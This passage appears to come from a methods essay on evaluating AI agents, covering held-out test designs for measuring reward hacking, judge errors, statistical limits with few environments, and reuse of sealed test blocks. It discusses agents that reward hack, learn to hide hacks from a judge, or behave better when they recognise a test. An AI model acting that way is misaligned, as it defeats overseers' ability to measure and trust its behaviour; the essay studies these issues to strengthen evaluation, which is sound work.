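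The proposed design below blocks by repository, grader type and date. The date cutoff is the latest date in the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning.

| Test | Repositories | Grader type | Task date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Seen | Seen | Before the cutoff |
| B | New | Seen | Before the cutoff |
| C | Seen | New | Before the cutoff |
| D | New | New | Before the cutoff |
| E | New | New | After the cutoff |

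The tasks in A are new even though their repositories are familiar. The evaluator can reuse A's tasks in C and B's tasks in D with a different grader, so that harder tasks can't cause a change in the hacking rate. Forks and copies of a repository go into the same block. In the tests before the cutoff, "new" means new to fine-tuning, since pretraining may have included the repository. Only E also excludes tasks whose solutions the base model could have memorized.

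In the closest precedent, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) held out a family of tasks. Their system rewrites the code of a research agent and keeps the versions that do best on a set of machine-learning, algorithm and harness tasks. They measured reward hacking on a different kind of task, the engineering of kernels, which are low-level programs for fast computation. The rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people, although the system never selected for less hacking. Because they held out only one family, it is unclear whether hacking would fall as much on other kinds of task.

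The judge that decides which solutions are hacks is another shared factor. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which measured other kinds of misbehaviour by agents, found that an earlier GPT-4.1 judge had overcounted one kind by about a factor of two, and that the error varied by training method. In another comparison, a gap of 0.083 between two methods shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both in the same batch. Evaluators of reward hacking should therefore run the old and new agents in the same session with the same judge, and have people check a sample. If a judge also supplied the training signal, the test needs a different judge, because the agent may have learned to hide hacks from the first one.

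The grader must accept correct solutions, but some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected them. Running a known solution first would find tasks whose tests reject it, though it may miss tests that depend on details of that solution.

A low hacking rate is hard to confirm with few repositories. Suppose the agent never hacks in 120 tasks, 10 from each of 12 new repositories. If the tasks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the hacking rate would be 2.5%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 63 and the limit is about 4.6%. If an agent hacks either every task in a repository or none of them, there are only 12 independent observations and the limit is 22%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no hacks, so they should estimate it from an earlier agent that did hack, or report the whole range of limits.

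### Few blocks and an unknown deployment

Comparing two systems requires a minimum number of blocks. Suppose probe A beats probe B in all four held-out environments. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if the probes were equally good, one of them would still win all four with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With six environments, the probability that one probe wins them all falls to about 3%. Tests that use the size of each win can give stronger evidence from the same number of environments, but they require more assumptions about how the differences vary.

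A second calculation helps when the developer can't describe the deployment well enough to match distances. If the tested environments and the next one come from the same population, each is equally likely to be the hardest, so the chance that the next is harder than all *k* tested environments is 1/(*k* + 1). That chance is 20% after four environments and 5% after 19. If the next environment comes from a different population, neither this calculation nor the lowest score on the ladder gives a guarantee. In that case, the developer can limit the claim to the kinds of novelty tested and check it against a random sample of logs after release.

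### Models that recognize tests

Every block in an ordinary evaluation is part of a test. If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests, new environments won't reveal this, just as new CoinRun levels didn't reveal the agent's goal. Revealing it would require cases that the model takes for real use. The deception datasets that a probe classified as tests suggest that such cases may be rare in current benchmarks.

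One possible check is to train a simple classifier to tell test episodes from ungraded logs of real use, then score it on whole environments and users left out of its training. If it separates them easily, the model under test probably has enough information to do the same. The evaluator could then remove the cues the classifier relies on and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the classifier fails, a more capable model might still succeed. Grading samples of real sessions avoids the problem more directly, but these samples are available only after release and may contain few examples of rare misbehaviour.

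### Held-out blocks wear out with use

A block of test data is no longer held out once its score influences a decision. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, the agent being revised sees one set of scores, and the program that chooses between versions uses another set hidden from the agent. In the main run, the system considered 99 rewrites, and the best agent's hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues don't treat this rise as evidence of generalization to other tasks, because they used the hidden scores for selection. Instead, they tested the agents on four outside benchmarks. The final version did best on two of them, and a version from the middle of the run did best on the other two. If a developer chose the earlier version for its score on the weather benchmark, one of the four, they would need a new benchmark to estimate how good it is at such tasks.

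Bertran and colleagues found that ordinary reuse does little harm when the validation set is large and its items are independent. A validation set made up of only a few blocks gives much less protection. Suppose a developer checks ten times whether the system passes, so there are 2¹⁰ possible sequences of answers. By their formula, 1,440 independent items guarantee with 95% probability that the reported error is within 6 percentage points of the true error. For claims about new environments, the independent units are the environments, and 12 of them guarantee only that it is within 67 points. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the formula can't rule out a large one.

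A developer can divide the blocks into three groups, one for training, one for routine comparisons and one for a sealed final test. The developer records every use of the sealed group and moves a block to the routine group once its result has led to a change. New repositories and newly written environments can replace it. If replacements are scarce, the developer can limit the sealed test to a single pass or fail result at release. Detailed scores show what to change, but using them means the block has to leave the sealed group sooner.
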